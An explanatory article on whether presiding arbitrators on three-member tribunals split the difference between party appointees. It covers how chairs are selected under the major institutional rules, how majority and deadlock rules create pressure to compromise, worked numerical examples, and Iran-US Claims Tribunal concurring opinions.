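# The presiding arbitrator between two party appointees, and whether the chair splits the difference

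## What does a presiding arbitrator do, and what counts as splitting the difference?

Arbitration is a private alternative to court. Two parties submit their dispute to one or more impartial people and agree in advance to be bound by the decision, called the award. Drahozal (2008), in *Busting Arbitration Myths*, describes the parties as hiring their own judge, who may be a lawyer or someone who knows the trade. Most parties agree to arbitrate before any dispute arises, through a clause in their contract. Unlike a mediator, who only helps the two sides reach their own settlement, an arbitrator can order one of them to pay. The hearings are closed to the public, and the loser can seldom appeal merely because the arbitrators decided wrongly.

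Arbitrators do two rather different jobs. In rights arbitration, the tribunal works out what an existing contract or law requires, such as whether a builder finished late and what the delay cost the owner. Interest arbitration sets new terms, such as next year's wages for a city's firefighters when the city and the union cannot agree. No contract yet fixes that wage, so choosing a figure between the two offers does not in itself ignore anyone's entitlement. The accusation of splitting the difference is more serious in rights arbitration, where a compromise may deny a party what it is already owed. Weber, Pascuzzo and colleagues (2014) note in *Challenging the “Splitting the Baby” Myth in International Arbitration* that commentators trace the supposed habit to the United States, where disputes between labour and management reportedly often end in split results.

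A dispute can go to one arbitrator or to three. The Court of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris administers arbitrations but does not decide them. Under the ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), if the parties have not agreed on a number, the Court appoints one arbitrator unless it thinks the dispute warrants three. Three can cost up to about three times as much in fees. McLean and Wilson (2008), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, collect reasons why parties pay for them anyway. A party may fear that nobody will hear its side unless it has chosen a member of the tribunal. When the stakes are high, it may not want to leave the decision to one person who could turn out to be irrational. Party appointees also tend to know the industry, and the third member can consult them on points he or she does not fully understand. The Jay Treaty of 1794 provided for this arrangement in disputes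 between the United States and Great Britain.

A tripartite tribunal has two party-appointed arbitrators, one named by each side, and a presiding arbitrator, who leads the case and votes with them. The presiding arbitrator is also called the chair or, in ICC cases, the president. Most modern rules, like the ICC's, require every arbitrator to be and remain impartial and independent of the parties, so the party appointees do not sit as advocates. American practice, however, long accepted openly partisan appointees.

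An umpire does a different job from a chair, although according to McLean and Wilson, Americans most often use "umpire" for the third member of any panel with two party appointees. Under the English *Arbitration Act 1996*, a chairman takes part in the tribunal's decisions along with the other two arbitrators. An umpire attends the proceedings and receives the same papers, but the two party-appointed arbitrators decide everything until they fail to agree. The umpire then replaces them and has power to decide "as if he were sole arbitrator". The complaint that the third arbitrator must bargain therefore applies only to chairs, since they may need a colleague's vote.

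### From the first procedural order to the draft award

Most of a chair's work is management. Kaplan and Mills's *The Role of the Chair in International Commercial Arbitration* describes it stage by stage. The chair first checks that the tribunal has at least apparent jurisdiction, meaning that arbitrators may decide this kind of dispute and that each of the three holds a valid appointment. The chair then deals with fees and communications. There should be one email group for everybody and another for the arbitrators alone, because arbitrators have sent private messages to the parties by pressing the wrong button. In one case this led to an application to remove the arbitrator.

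The tribunal then issues its first procedural order, which sets the timetable for written submissions and the way it will take evidence. The other two arbitrators often let the chair sign procedural orders alone. Kaplan and Mills were writing under older ICC rules, which also required Terms of Reference, a document summarizing each side's case and usually listing the issues. *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* (Salomon, 2026) explains that tribunals may do without that document under the current rules, which came into force on 1 June 2026. They must still hold a case management conference within 30 days of receiving the file.

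An early decision about expert evidence directly affects how the tribunal will arrive at a figure. By default, each party hires its own expert to calculate the loss, and Kaplan and Mills complain that some of these experts see their role as backing up counsel. The chair can propose that the two experts meet and write a joint report on where they agree, where they differ and why. The tribunal can also engage its own expert. Without a step like these, the arbitrators may have two partisan figures and no good way to check either.

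At the hearing, the chair keeps order and makes sure each side gets a reasonable and roughly equal chance to present its case. Kaplan and Mills advise the chair to stay as passive as the situation allows and leave most of the questioning to counsel.

In most disputes about money, the tribunal then has to decide liability, which is whether the respondent (the party the claim is made against) owes anything, and quantum, which is how much. Some tribunals hear the two separately and reach quantum only if they have found liability. The distinction matters for splitting the difference because liability on a given claim is normally a yes-or-no question, while quantum is a point on a scale. Arbitrators who are half convinced that the respondent broke the contract must first decide whether it did, and may not award half the loss because they are unsure. If doubts about liability affect the figure,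 the award is a compromise even if the arithmetic is correct.

Kaplan and Mills advise the chair to hear the other two arbitrators before giving a view in the deliberations, and to lead the discussion issue by issue if the others hesitate. They describe this as "mediating between the views of the other arbitrators", which is close to what the critics suspect. The chair then usually writes a first draft of the award and circulates it for comment. A tribunal secretary may help with the paperwork, but the ICC rules forbid the tribunal to delegate its decision-making. The rules also require the tribunal to give written reasons and to send the draft to the ICC Court before anyone signs it. The Court can require changes of form and point out problems of substance, but it must leave the decision to the arbitrators.

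### Law first, fairness only by agreement

Arbitrators do not have a general licence to do what seems fair. The ICC rules let the parties choose the law that governs their dispute; if they choose none, the tribunal applies the law it finds appropriate. It may decide by fairness instead of strict law, traditionally called acting as *amiable compositeur* or deciding *ex aequo et bono*, "only if the parties have agreed to give it such powers". In English law, Part I of the Arbitration Act 1996 similarly requires the tribunal to follow the law the parties have chosen, or other considerations if they so agree.

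Even under that agreement, a tribunal with power to decide by fairness would still have to work out what is fair between these two parties rather than simply meet in the middle, and it might conclude that one of them should get everything.

### Four things that people call splitting the baby

The phrase "splitting the baby" comes from 1 Kings 3, where Solomon threatens to cut a child in two between two women who each claim to be its mother, but gives it whole to the woman who gives up her claim to save it. In arbitration the phrase is used loosely. Weber and colleagues start from the narrow idea of dividing the damages in half, while Drahozal uses it to mean making compromise awards. People apply the label to at least four different things, and only some of them are wrong.

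The midpoint is the figure halfway between what the two sides ask the tribunal to award. A tribunal can properly award that figure when the evidence supports it, as it sometimes will. Choosing a figure *because* it is the midpoint is improper unless the parties have asked for that, since the tribunal is then basing its award on their demands rather than on the law and the evidence.

A **partial award** gives the claimant something, but less than the full claim. This is not suspicious in itself, because a claim usually bundles several items of loss, and a claimant may prove some and fail on the rest. Weber and colleagues summarise Soia Mentschikoff's 1961 study of American awards. She judged that the arbitrators had reached the partial awards in it "in a judicial manner", by striking out particular items that the facts or the law did not support.

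In a **trade**, one arbitrator gives way on the late-delivery claim, another gives way on interest, and each party wins something. This is the real abuse, because the arbitrators have no authority to decide that way, and an appointee who bargains for the party that chose him breaches his duty of impartiality. The award also misleads its readers, because the written reasons cannot be the arbitrators' actual reasons for their votes. If the parties had wanted such a deal, they could have made it themselves for less money. A trade can produce a total far from the midpoint, and an honest tribunal may also find for the claimant on one issue and for the respondent on the next. The decision is a trade if any arbitrator would have voted differently on an issue had it been the only one in the dispute.

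Persuasion happens when arbitrators start with different views, argue, and some of them change their minds. Weber and colleagues treat this as an ordinary part of deliberation, and there seems to be little point in having three arbitrators without it. An arbitrator who puts the loss at 5 million might move to 6 million, as a conscientious judge would, after a colleague explains why a set of invoices belongs in the calculation. It would be a trade if the arbitrator moved because the colleague would otherwise withhold a vote.

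In practice, persuasion can be hard to tell apart from trading, and the wish for unanimity makes it harder. Kaplan and Mills want the chair to do their best to get all three signatures, without bullying anyone, because a losing party may accept a unanimous award more readily. They describe an arbitrator who insists on many changes to the draft, gets them, and then refuses to sign. Their remedy is for the chair to say at the beginning that the changes will stand only if that arbitrator signs. This does little harm if the changes concern tone, but if they affect a finding or a figure, the tribunal has traded part of its decision for a signature.

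Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Puma v Estudio 2000* (2017) puts less weight on consensus and describes deliberation as an exchange of arguments that must include every arbitrator but need not end in agreement. In the case the post is named after, the Spanish Supreme Court ordered arbitrators who had excluded a colleague from the deliberations to pay Puma, the sportswear company, 1.5 million euros plus interest.

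Much of the disagreement over whether arbitrators split the difference comes from people answering different questions. *What really matters when an arbitration award is made* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2021) says that compromise is "rarely, if ever, the order of the day" and notes that awards often go completely to one party. This is a fair reply to the claim that arbitrators routinely award the midpoint. It is a weaker reply to the worry that they trade concessions, because some awards are partial, and counting outcomes doesn't show whether the tribunal rejected unproven items or made a deal.

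### Ten million, two million and six

Suppose a warehouse owner claims 10 million from a builder for defective work, and the builder concedes 2 million. The tribunal finds that the evidence supports 6 million. This is the merits figure, the amount that law and evidence support regardless of what the parties ask for. The midpoint between the two positions is also 6 million, so a tribunal that averaged them without considering the evidence would award the same sum. The amount of an award therefore can't prove on its own that the tribunal compromised.

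Now let the evidence support 9 million, with the parties' positions unchanged. The midpoint is still 6 million, so a tribunal that follows the merits awards 9 and one that splits the difference awards 6. A tribunal might also go only part of the way. The midpoint weight, *w*, expresses how far it goes on a scale from 0 to 1:

award = *w* × midpoint + (1 − *w*) × merits figure

If the midpoint is 6 million and the merits figure is 9 million, an award of 9 million means a weight *w* of 0, an award of 7.5 million a weight of one half, and an award of 6 million a weight of 1. In the original version of the case, both figures are 6 million, so the award is 6 million whatever the weight, and nobody can infer *w* from it.

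In the second version of compromise, the owner might prove 5 million in repairs and 4 million in lost rent, and claim another million for damage to reputation without any evidence. One party appointee favours the full 9 million proved, and the other wants to stay close to 2 million. The chair gets them both to sign an award of 6 million by allowing the repairs in full, cutting the rent to 1 million and describing the rest as speculative. To an outsider, this looks like any other partial award, with one item allowed, one reduced and one refused. An outsider could identify it as a compromise only by knowing that the evidence supported all of the lost rent.

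An award that falls between the two parties' positions doesn't show that the chair split the difference. A tribunal normally may not give more than the claimant asks, and it has little reason to give less than the respondent admits, so the correct award of 9 million also falls between them. Half of the claim, which would be 5 million here, is the midpoint between the positions only when the respondent concedes nothing.

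The example also shows that splitting the difference rewards an inflated claim. Each extra million that the owner demands raises the midpoint by half a million but doesn't change the merits figure. If the owner had left out the unsupported claim for reputation and asked only for the 9 million that the evidence supported, a tribunal that splits the difference would have awarded 5.5 million instead of 6 million.

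## How is the presiding arbitrator chosen?

The selection process alone could produce chairs who lean toward the middle. Each side usually has some say over who presides, and a candidate whom either side strongly dislikes is unlikely to be chosen. The remaining candidates might then be people who prefer to give each side something. How likely that is depends partly on who chooses the chair, and arbitration rules provide several ways of choosing.

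### Who chooses, and what happens if they can't agree

The two party appointees often choose the chair together. This is the default under the arbitration rules of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which parties can adopt without hiring an institution to run the case. Under the current text, UNCITRAL (2021), the appointees have 30 days to agree on a chair.

The appointees may consult the parties about names or keep the choice to themselves. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution (ICDR), the international division of the American Arbitration Association, regulates these conversations in its *International Rules* (2021). A party may discuss possible chairs privately with the person it is thinking of appointing, as long as the parties or their appointees will take part in the selection, but it may not discuss the case privately with a candidate for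 chair. A party can therefore pass names and objections along through its own appointee. When the appointees consult the parties this way, both parties have in effect vetted the chair.

The parties can also agree on a chair directly. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, mostly handles claims by foreign investors against states, but it also runs cases under the UNCITRAL rules. ICSID's *Number of Arbitrators and Method of Appointment* lists the two most common arrangements for three-member tribunals in UNCITRAL cases. Either the parties try to agree on the chair, or their appointees do. If they fail, ICSID's Secretary-General appoints the chair. The parties sometimes exchange lists of candidates and tell each other whom they would accept. One side normally can't choose the chair alone. Under the rules of the London Court of International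 Arbitration (LCIA, 2020), a party may nominate the chair on its own only if the parties have agreed to that in writing.

A third possibility is that an institution appoints the chair from the start. The ICC's Court does this unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. It normally asks one of the ICC's national committees to propose somebody, and it may reject the proposal and ask again, try another committee or appoint someone directly. It must consider the candidate's nationality, residence, experience, expertise and availability, among other things. Under an agreed procedure, the parties or their appointees usually have 30 days from the day the two party appointees are in place to nominate someone. The nominee still needs confirmation, and the parties can comment on any disclosure that might cast doubt on the nominee's impartiality.

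In LCIA arbitrations, only the LCIA Court can appoint an arbitrator, so a choice by the parties or their appointees is formally a nomination. The Court must give due regard to a selection method that the parties have agreed in writing, but it must refuse a nominee whom it finds partial or otherwise unsuitable.

An institution may send both parties the same list of names instead of naming a chair itself. Each party crosses out the people it objects to, numbers the rest in order of preference and returns the list, without having to show it to the other side. The institution then appoints a chair from the names neither party crossed out, following the parties' order of preference. The list must contain at least three names under the UNCITRAL rules and under the rules that ICC (2018) issued for cases in which it only appoints arbitrators. The parties get 15 days to answer. The ICDR also allows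 15 days, and it treats a party that misses the deadline as having accepted every name.

Without deadlines, a party could delay the case by refusing every name. Once the 30 days under the UNCITRAL rules have passed, either party can turn to the appointing authority, a person or body with power to choose for them. If the parties never named an authority, they can ask the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague to designate one, which then picks the chair. PCA's *UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules* describes this process for the 1976 version of the rules. If the authority fails to appoint anyone within 30 days of a request, the current version lets a party go back to the PCA. National law may also help, as in England, where a party can apply to the court if the agreed procedure fails.

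| Rules | Default route to a chair | Time limit | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, 2026 | The ICC Court appoints | 30 days for a nomination, if the parties agreed on another route | The Court may not appoint a party's compatriot, except in suitable cases where no party objects |
| ICDR, 2021 | The parties agree on a person or a method; failing that, the ICDR appoints and may use a list | 45 days from the start of the case, then appointment at a party's request | No bar; the ICDR may choose from a third country |
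| LCIA, 2020 | The LCIA Court appoints, with regard to any agreed method or nomination | Promptly after the respondent's answer, or after 28 days if there is none | No compatriot of a party where the parties' nationalities differ, unless the other side agrees in writing |
| UNCITRAL, 2021 | The two party appointees choose; failing that, the appointing authority | 30 days from the second appointment | No bar; the 1976 text advises the authority to consider a third nationality |
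| ICSID, for UNCITRAL cases | The two party appointees choose; failing that, ICSID's Secretary-General, normally from a list | 30 days from the second appointment, then 15 days to return the list | As for UNCITRAL |

The default is different in cases under the ICSID Convention, the treaty that set up the centre. The parties themselves are supposed to agree on the president, and if they haven't agreed after 90 days, either can ask for an appointment.

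The nationality restrictions exclude some candidates before anyone has expressed a preference. They apply to the nationalities of companies as well as individuals. Under the LCIA rules, a company counts as a national of the place where it is incorporated and managed, and also shares the nationality of its controlling shareholders. If one party is a French builder with a German parent company, neither a French nor a German national could chair the tribunal unless the other side agreed. Sharing a party's nationality is weak evidence of how an arbitrator will decide, but the restriction saves the parties from arguing about it.

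### How often the parties leave it to someone else

Institutions publish figures on who selects arbitrators, but they usually don't count chairs separately. According to ICC's *Dispute Resolution 2025 Statistics* (2026), the parties nominated 804 arbitrators in 2025 (58%), party appointees nominated 208 (15%) and the Court appointed 370 (27%). The 804 must be mostly party appointees, and the 370 include sole arbitrators, so neither number shows how many chairs the parties or the Court chose.

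The 208 are more useful because two party appointees can only nominate a chair, and the law firm Stewarts reads the figure the same way. We can use it to estimate roughly what share of chairs are chosen this way. In 2025, 58% of ICC cases went to three arbitrators and 42% to one, so a hundred cases would need 216 arbitrators (58 × 3 + 42). At that rate, the year's 1,386 appointments would fill about 640 tribunals. About 370 of those would have a chair, and 208 is a little over half of 370. The estimate could be off by several points because the total includes a few dozen replacements for arbitrators who left, and the year's appointments need not match the year's cases exactly. Still, it suggests that parties often depart from the ICC's default, under which the Court would choose the chair, and let their own appointees choose instead.

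Figures from the other institutions are less detailed. According to Linklaters' *LCIA 2024 Casework Report*, the parties or their nominees selected nearly two thirds of LCIA arbitrators, and the LCIA Court selected one third. ICSID made 88 of the 240 appointments to its cases in 2025, or 37%. That total includes conciliators and members of the committees that hear requests to annul an award, so the rate for tribunal presidents could be quite different.

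### Five candidates and one strike each

The list procedure is the easiest method to check for a bias toward moderates, because every step is explicit. Suppose the warehouse owner and the builder receive five names, P, Q, R, S and T. P is the most sympathetic to claimants and T the most sympathetic to respondents, with the others spread evenly between them. Each party may strike one name. The owner, as claimant, strikes T and ranks the rest in the order P, Q, R, S. The builder strikes P and ranks the rest T, S, R, Q. The institution adds the two rankings for each remaining candidate and appoints the one with the lowest total.

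| Candidate | Owner's rank | Builder's rank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | struck | out |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| S | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| T | struck | 1 | out |

The strikes remove the two extremes, but the ranking leaves Q, R and S tied at 6 instead of picking R, the candidate in the middle. The remaining candidates always tie when the parties want exactly opposite things, because each place a candidate gains in one party's ranking is lost in the other's. The institution then has to break the tie. In an UNCITRAL case run by ICSID, the Secretary-General selects one of the tied candidates and informs the parties. The chair could as easily be Q or S, who each lean slightly toward one side, as R.

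A different number of strikes changes the result. With two each, the owner would remove S and T and the builder would remove P and Q, leaving only R. A list of three names with one strike each also leaves only the middle candidate. However, the ICDR sets no limit on strikes. If each side struck everyone except its two favourites, no name would remain on both lists, and the ICDR would appoint someone without sending another list. If the builder missed the 15-day deadline, the ICDR would treat all five candidates as acceptable to the builder and invite the owner's first choice, P.

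The example so far assumes that the parties care only about a candidate's leaning. Real parties also want someone competent, and they may agree on who that is. Suppose S trained as a structural engineer and the case turns on whether the foundations are sound. The owner might accept a slight leaning toward builders to get a chair who can follow the expert evidence, and move S up to second place, ahead of Q and R. S then has a total of 4, against 7 for each of the others, and wins outright. So a list can produce a chair with a leaning even when both parties rank the candidates sensibly.

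### Does an acceptable chair compromise?

Joint selection tends to keep out candidates whom either side considers hostile, and under some arrangements it picks the most moderate person available. Such a chair won't necessarily make moderate awards, because a leaning in the example describes how a candidate thinks about a type of dispute before reading the file. T might enforce every deadline in a construction contract to the letter, and P might readily excuse owners who complain late, while R does neither. If the evidence in the warehouse case supports 9 million, R's outlook gives R no reason to move toward the midpoint of 6 million. R may well reach 9 million more easily than T would.

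A moderate outlook can even make lopsided awards more likely on questions of liability. Suppose the builder argues that the owner brought the whole claim too late. T leans towards accepting this defence, P leans towards rejecting it, and R leans neither way. If R decides on the documents, the owner gets either 9 million or nothing.

A moderate outlook could produce a moderate figure in one way. R may know from experience that defects like these usually cost about 6 million to repair, rely too heavily on that expectation and award 7 million when the evidence supports 9 million. In the earlier formula, this looks like a midpoint weight of two thirds, but R hasn't split the difference between the parties. If the owner had claimed 14 million on the same evidence, the midpoint would have risen to 8 million, while R's expectation would have stayed at 6 million. R has still made a mistake, and an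 arbitrator with a stronger leaning could make a larger one.

The case against joint selection is better made by looking at candidates' records. Parties have good reason to study those records before agreeing on an arbitrator, because removing one afterwards is hard. In 2025, parties in ICC cases filed 38 challenges against arbitrators of all kinds, and the Court accepted two. Suppose three candidates have equally moderate opinions, but in recent cases U gave owners everything they asked for, V gave them nothing, and W always awarded something in between. The owner's lawyers object to V and the builder's lawyers object to U, so W presides. Nobody has acted improperly, and W need not have been seeking future appointments, which is a separate suspicion. But if this happens in case after case, people like W will chair far more tribunals than people like U and V, and the system will reward arbitrators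 for never having badly upset anyone.

This argument assumes that lawyers read arbitrators' records without considering how strong the claims were. U may have heard four strong claims in a row, and W may have heard claims in which half the items had no evidence behind them. The argument also leaves out a fourth candidate, X, who is known for following the evidence and has both granted claims in full and dismissed them outright. X favours neither side, so the parties have no obvious reason to prefer W.

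Parties who are afraid of losing might both prefer a compromiser, as a kind of insurance. Suppose the owner claims 10 million from the builder, and both think the evidence is equally likely to prove all of it or none. X would award the owner either 10 million or nothing, while W would award about 5 million. The average is the same, but a builder who would go bankrupt paying 10 million would prefer W, and so might an owner who needs at least some money to repair the roof.

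Confident parties want the opposite. If the owner's lawyers expect the evidence to prove 9 million and the builder's lawyers expect it to prove only 3 million, each side believes it will do better with X than with a chair who awards 6 million, so both choose X. This is probably common in disputes that reach a hearing, since parties who agree about the likely result can settle and save the fees. Whether joint selection favours compromisers therefore depends on whether those choosing are more frightened or more confident, which may well differ between a small contractor and a multinational.

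The available figures are only indirect evidence on this, but they show that it matters who selects. Stewarts reports that women received 44.6% of the ICC Court's own appointments in 2025, but 30% of party appointees' nominations for chair and 23% of parties' nominations. The three groups were not filling the same mix of posts, and gender is no guide to whether an arbitrator favours compromise. Still, differences this large make it plausible that the selection routes also produce arbitrators who differ in other ways.

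Selectors also often have some record to go on. Only 13% of the 2025 appointments that ICSID counted went to people new to its cases. In commercial arbitration the record is harder to assess. ICC arbitrators must generally keep their cases confidential, though an online directory of ICC tribunals lists each arbitrator's name, role and method of selection, the industry, and the lawyers involved. A lawyer can use it to find and call people who have appeared before a candidate, but each will give one side's account of a win or a loss. If reputations form mainly this way, a chair who rules firmly for one side risks a bad reference from the other, which gives some support to the worry about inoffensive people.

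None of these figures links how a chair was chosen to the award that followed. Settling the question would require comparing awards by jointly chosen chairs with awards by institution-appointed chairs in similar disputes. A plain comparison could mislead, because parties who can't agree on a chair probably have a more bitter dispute to begin with. It would be better to group cases by the selection method written into the arbitration clause, because the clause usually predates the dispute. The ICC directory could supply the method of selection, but the awards are harder to get, since the ICC rules provide certified copies only to the parties.

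## Does sitting between two party appointees force the chair to compromise?

A chair who dislikes compromise may still have to bargain, because a tribunal of three usually needs two votes to make an award. W. Michael Reisman, an American scholar of international law, wrote in *Systems of Control in International Adjudication and Arbitration* (1992) that the "dynamic of compromise is almost forced upon a chairman" who sits with two party appointees (quoted in Weber and colleagues).

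Reisman's reason was that several codes of ethics allowed a party appointee to take the side of the party that chose him. This fairly described American practice at the time. McLean and Wilson describe a 1977 code, issued jointly by the American Arbitration Association and the American Bar Association, that presumed party appointees were not neutral. An appointee could discuss any aspect of the case privately with his party, as long as the other side knew such conversations would take place. A revision in the early 2000s reversed the presumption and banned the private conversations. International tribunals had already expected all three arbitrators to be neutral for years. Reisman's reason therefore now applies mainly where appointees favour their parties despite the rules. People disagree about how common that is. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the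 Meaning of Impartiality*, considers most of the empirical claims of such bias deeply flawed.

The need for a majority can create pressure to compromise even if nobody is partisan. Pieter Sanders, who helped draft the UNCITRAL rules, wrote in a 1977 commentary that arbitrators who need a majority must go on deliberating until they have one. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the builder broke the contract, two of the three will always agree unless somebody refuses to vote. The pressure therefore falls mostly on the amount of damages, because three honest arbitrators can put the same loss at three different figures, and then at least one of them has to change their figure before the tribunal can make an award.

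### What happens when no two arbitrators agree

Whether the chair has to move toward an appointee's position depends on the deadlock rule. The UNCITRAL rules require a majority for any award. Without a majority, the chair may decide questions of procedure alone, subject to revision by the full tribunal, but may not decide alone who owes what. ICSID tribunals also decide by a majority of all their members. An abstention counts as a vote against, so an appointee can't let the chair's figure through by abstaining. ASEAN's *ACIA-Section B*, part of an investment agreement between Southeast Asian states, also requires a majority of votes, and the article on the tribunal contains no fallback if there isn't one.

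The ICC rules also start from a majority, but if there is none, the president makes the award alone. Under the English Arbitration Act, the chairman's view likewise prevails by default when there is neither unanimity nor a majority. The LCIA rules apply the same fallback issue by issue. According to Weber and colleagues, letting the chair decide alone is the most common fallback among rules that provide one. It can matter even if no chair uses it, because an appointee has little to gain by withholding his signature if he knows the chair can do without it.

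An umpire doesn't need anyone else's vote either. Older statutes in England, Ireland and New Zealand provided for umpires, but tribunals of three and sole arbitrators gradually replaced them. *Get Rid of the Presiding Arbitrator?* (Gorjão Henriques, 2014) discusses a proposal to bring umpires back. The two party-appointed arbitrators would share the fees equally if they agreed. If they didn't, the umpire would receive half and each of them a quarter.

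The fee split would give the two party-appointed arbitrators a financial reason to bargain, since each would lose half his fee by holding out. Gorjão Henriques also worries that the umpire might have to go through the whole case again, and that parties might start to appoint people who openly represented them. He still thinks the idea could save time and money.

### Two million, seven million and ten million

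Suppose again that the warehouse owner claims 10 million and the builder concedes 2 million, so the midpoint is 6 million. This time the chair thinks the evidence supports 7 million. The owner's appointee favours 10 million and the builder's favours 2 million.

If the arbitrators compare two figures at a time, and each votes for the one closer to his or her own, the chair's figure of 7 million beats every other. The owner's appointee joins the chair in rejecting any lower figure, such as 6 million, and the builder's appointee does the same for any higher figure, such as 8 million. Economists call this the median voter theorem, because the middle opinion wins, and here that is the chair's. The result would still be 7 million if the owner claimed 100 million and the owner's appointee supported the whole claim, although the midpoint would then be 51 million.

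This assumes that the arbitrators will vote for the better of two figures even if they dislike both. An appointee could instead refuse to sign anything below or above a certain amount. Suppose the owner's appointee will sign only for 8 million or more, and the builder's appointee only for 4 million or less. A chair who favors 7 million but needs a majority can get one by going up to 8 million or down to 4 million. A chair who wants to stay as close as possible to the evidence will choose 8 million.

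The chair has compromised, but moved away from the midpoint. In the formula for the midpoint weight, an award of 8 million would require a *w* of −1, which is outside the scale. An outsider looking only at the amounts would see that the owner had won most of the claim and would have no reason to suspect a bargain. Bargaining can therefore produce awards that do not cluster around the middle.

The chair might also hold firm and wait for the owner's appointee to give in. If no two arbitrators agree, there is no award, which is usually worse for the owner, who is waiting for money, than for the builder, who still has it. An owner's appointee who understands this may sign for 7 million after a few more months. The builder's appointee has less to fear from delay, so the majority requirement probably gives more leverage to the appointee of whichever party benefits from waiting.

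Wanting a unanimous award can lead the chair to change the figure even when the rules don't. Suppose the owner's appointee will sign for 5 million or more, and the builder's appointee for 6 million or less. The chair already has a majority for 7 million, because the owner's appointee will sign it. A chair who wants all three signatures, as Kaplan and Mills recommend, must choose a figure between 5 and 6 million, and 6 million is the closest to 7. The award now equals the midpoint, but only because 6 million is the most the builder's appointee will sign for. If that limit were 5.5 million, the award would be 5.5 million. In either case, the owner receives at least 1 million less than the majority could have awarded.

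The table gives the results in millions for both sets of limits, on the assumption that an umpire would assess the evidence as the chair does.

| Rule or aim | Owner's appointee signs 8 or more, builder's 4 or less | Owner's appointee signs 5 or more, builder's 6 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Majority required | 8 | 7 |
| Chair decides alone if there is no majority | 7 | 7 |
| Chair wants all three signatures | no such award | 6 |
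| Umpire decides if the other two disagree | 7 | between 5 and 6, without the umpire |

An umpire is free to follow the evidence, but decides only if the two appointees fail to agree, and here they can agree on any figure from 5 to 6 million. An owner's appointee who expected the umpire to award 7 million would hold out for more, but would have to guess, because the umpire has not yet given a view.

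### Trading one issue for another

Most disputes involve several issues, so the arbitrators have more to bargain with. Suppose the owner's claim of 10 million consists of 5 million for repairs, 4 million for lost rent and 1 million for damage to reputation. The chair accepts the repairs in full but rejects the lost rent, because the warehouse would have stood empty anyway. The three arbitrators value the items as follows, in millions.

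| Item | Owner's appointee | Chair | Builder's appointee | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Lost rent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reputation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Each item has a majority that includes the chair, but only the chair supports the total of 5 million. The owner's appointee thinks it is 4 million too low, and the builder's appointee thinks it is 3 million too high. If the award as a whole needs a majority and both appointees refuse to sign, it doesn't have one.

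The owner's appointee might now offer to sign if the chair allows half of the rent. The award rises to 7 million, and the stated reason is that the owner proved a loss of rent for part of the period. This is a trade, because the chair would have rejected the rent claim entirely if it had been the only item in dispute. The trade also moves the award from below the midpoint to above it.

The tribunal can avoid the trade if arbitrators accept the result of each vote. The owner's appointee, who lost on the rent, could sign an award for 5 million and dissent on that item. The LCIA rules support this approach, since they let the chair decide any single issue on which there is no majority. Under the ICC rules, the chair could make the award of 5 million alone.

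Arbitrators can trade more discreetly over items that have no obviously correct value. The decision on who pays the legal costs suits this because it comes at the end and tribunals have wide discretion over it. Weber and colleagues quote the arbitration lawyer James Carter, who wrote in 2012 of a suspicion that costs become part of the bargaining over the overall result. To get the builder's appointee to sign for 7 million, the chair might only need to order the owner to pay its own lawyers. Someone who compared only the damages with the claim would miss that trade.

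In American pay disputes, bargaining of this kind is fairly open. A contributor to the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Arbitration Forums Revisited* describes parties who take extreme positions because they expect the panel to look for a middle ground. The parties leave their appointees room to bargain when the arbitrators meet privately, so the arbitrators make any compromise. But these are interest arbitrations, where a compromise is less objectionable.

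### Arbitrators who explained why they signed

Arbitrators normally keep their deliberations secret, so direct evidence of bargaining is rare, and much of it comes from the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. Mosk explains in *Lessons From The Hague* that the 1981 Algiers Accords created the tribunal, which hears claims by each country's nationals against the other's government and claims between the two governments. Each government appoints three of its nine members, and the other three come from third countries. Most private claims went to chambers of three, with one member from each group and the third-country member as chair. Under the tribunal's version of the UNCITRAL rules, a chamber needs two votes to make an award.

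Several American members of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal published opinions explaining that they had voted for an award they disagreed with because otherwise there would have been no award. The clearest example involves Economy Forms, an Iowa company that made metal forms for shaping concrete. In 1978 an Iranian construction company called Mana placed five orders with it worth about $1.7 million. Most of the goods never left Iowa, and Mana denied that four of the five contracts existed. In its *Award* (1983), a chamber of the Tribunal rejected that defence and ordered Mana to pay $1.5 million.

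Economy Forms had claimed $3,079,459 from Mana, including storage and interest. Holtzmann (1983) went through the claim item by item in *Concurring Opinion of Howard M. Holtzmann*. He deducted $200,000 in undocumented handling and storage charges, $71,750 in interest and $41,685 in freight, and arrived at $2,766,024. He complained that his chamber had called its lump sum equitable without explaining the calculation. But he signed, on the principle that "something is better than nothing", because the Iranian member, Kashani, had dissented, the hearing had closed four months earlier, and seven other cases were waiting.

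The amount looks suspicious because Mana denied owing anything, and the award came within $40,000 of the midpoint, about $1.54 million. It was also less than the price of the goods. The chamber may have had a legitimate reason, such as a belief that Economy Forms could still sell some of them, although Holtzmann thought that more than four years without a buyer had proved it could not. Nobody can check the chamber's reasoning without a calculation. The opinion is good evidence that Holtzmann gave up more than $1.2 million of what he thought the company was owed. It is weak evidence about the chair, because Holtzmann didn't reveal what the chair would have awarded alone. The chair may have come down to $1.5 million in the hope of winning Kashani's vote, come up to it to win Holtzmann's, or believed in that figure from the start.

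Holtzmann did something similar six months later, when the same chamber decided whether Iran had expropriated a housing project near Tehran. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, Lagergren was the chair and Kashani again dissented. Holtzmann (1983), in *Concurring Opinion of Howard M. Holtzmann*, explains that he joined "with reluctance" to secure a majority for the finding that Iran had taken the property of Starrett Housing, the American developer. To do so, he had to accept 31 January 1980 as the date of the taking. He believed the taking had clearly happened by the end of July 1979, after armed men had entered the site and a government-controlled bank had frozen the project's accounts. A concession on a date is harder to detect than one on a sum of money, although the date could affect the compensation.

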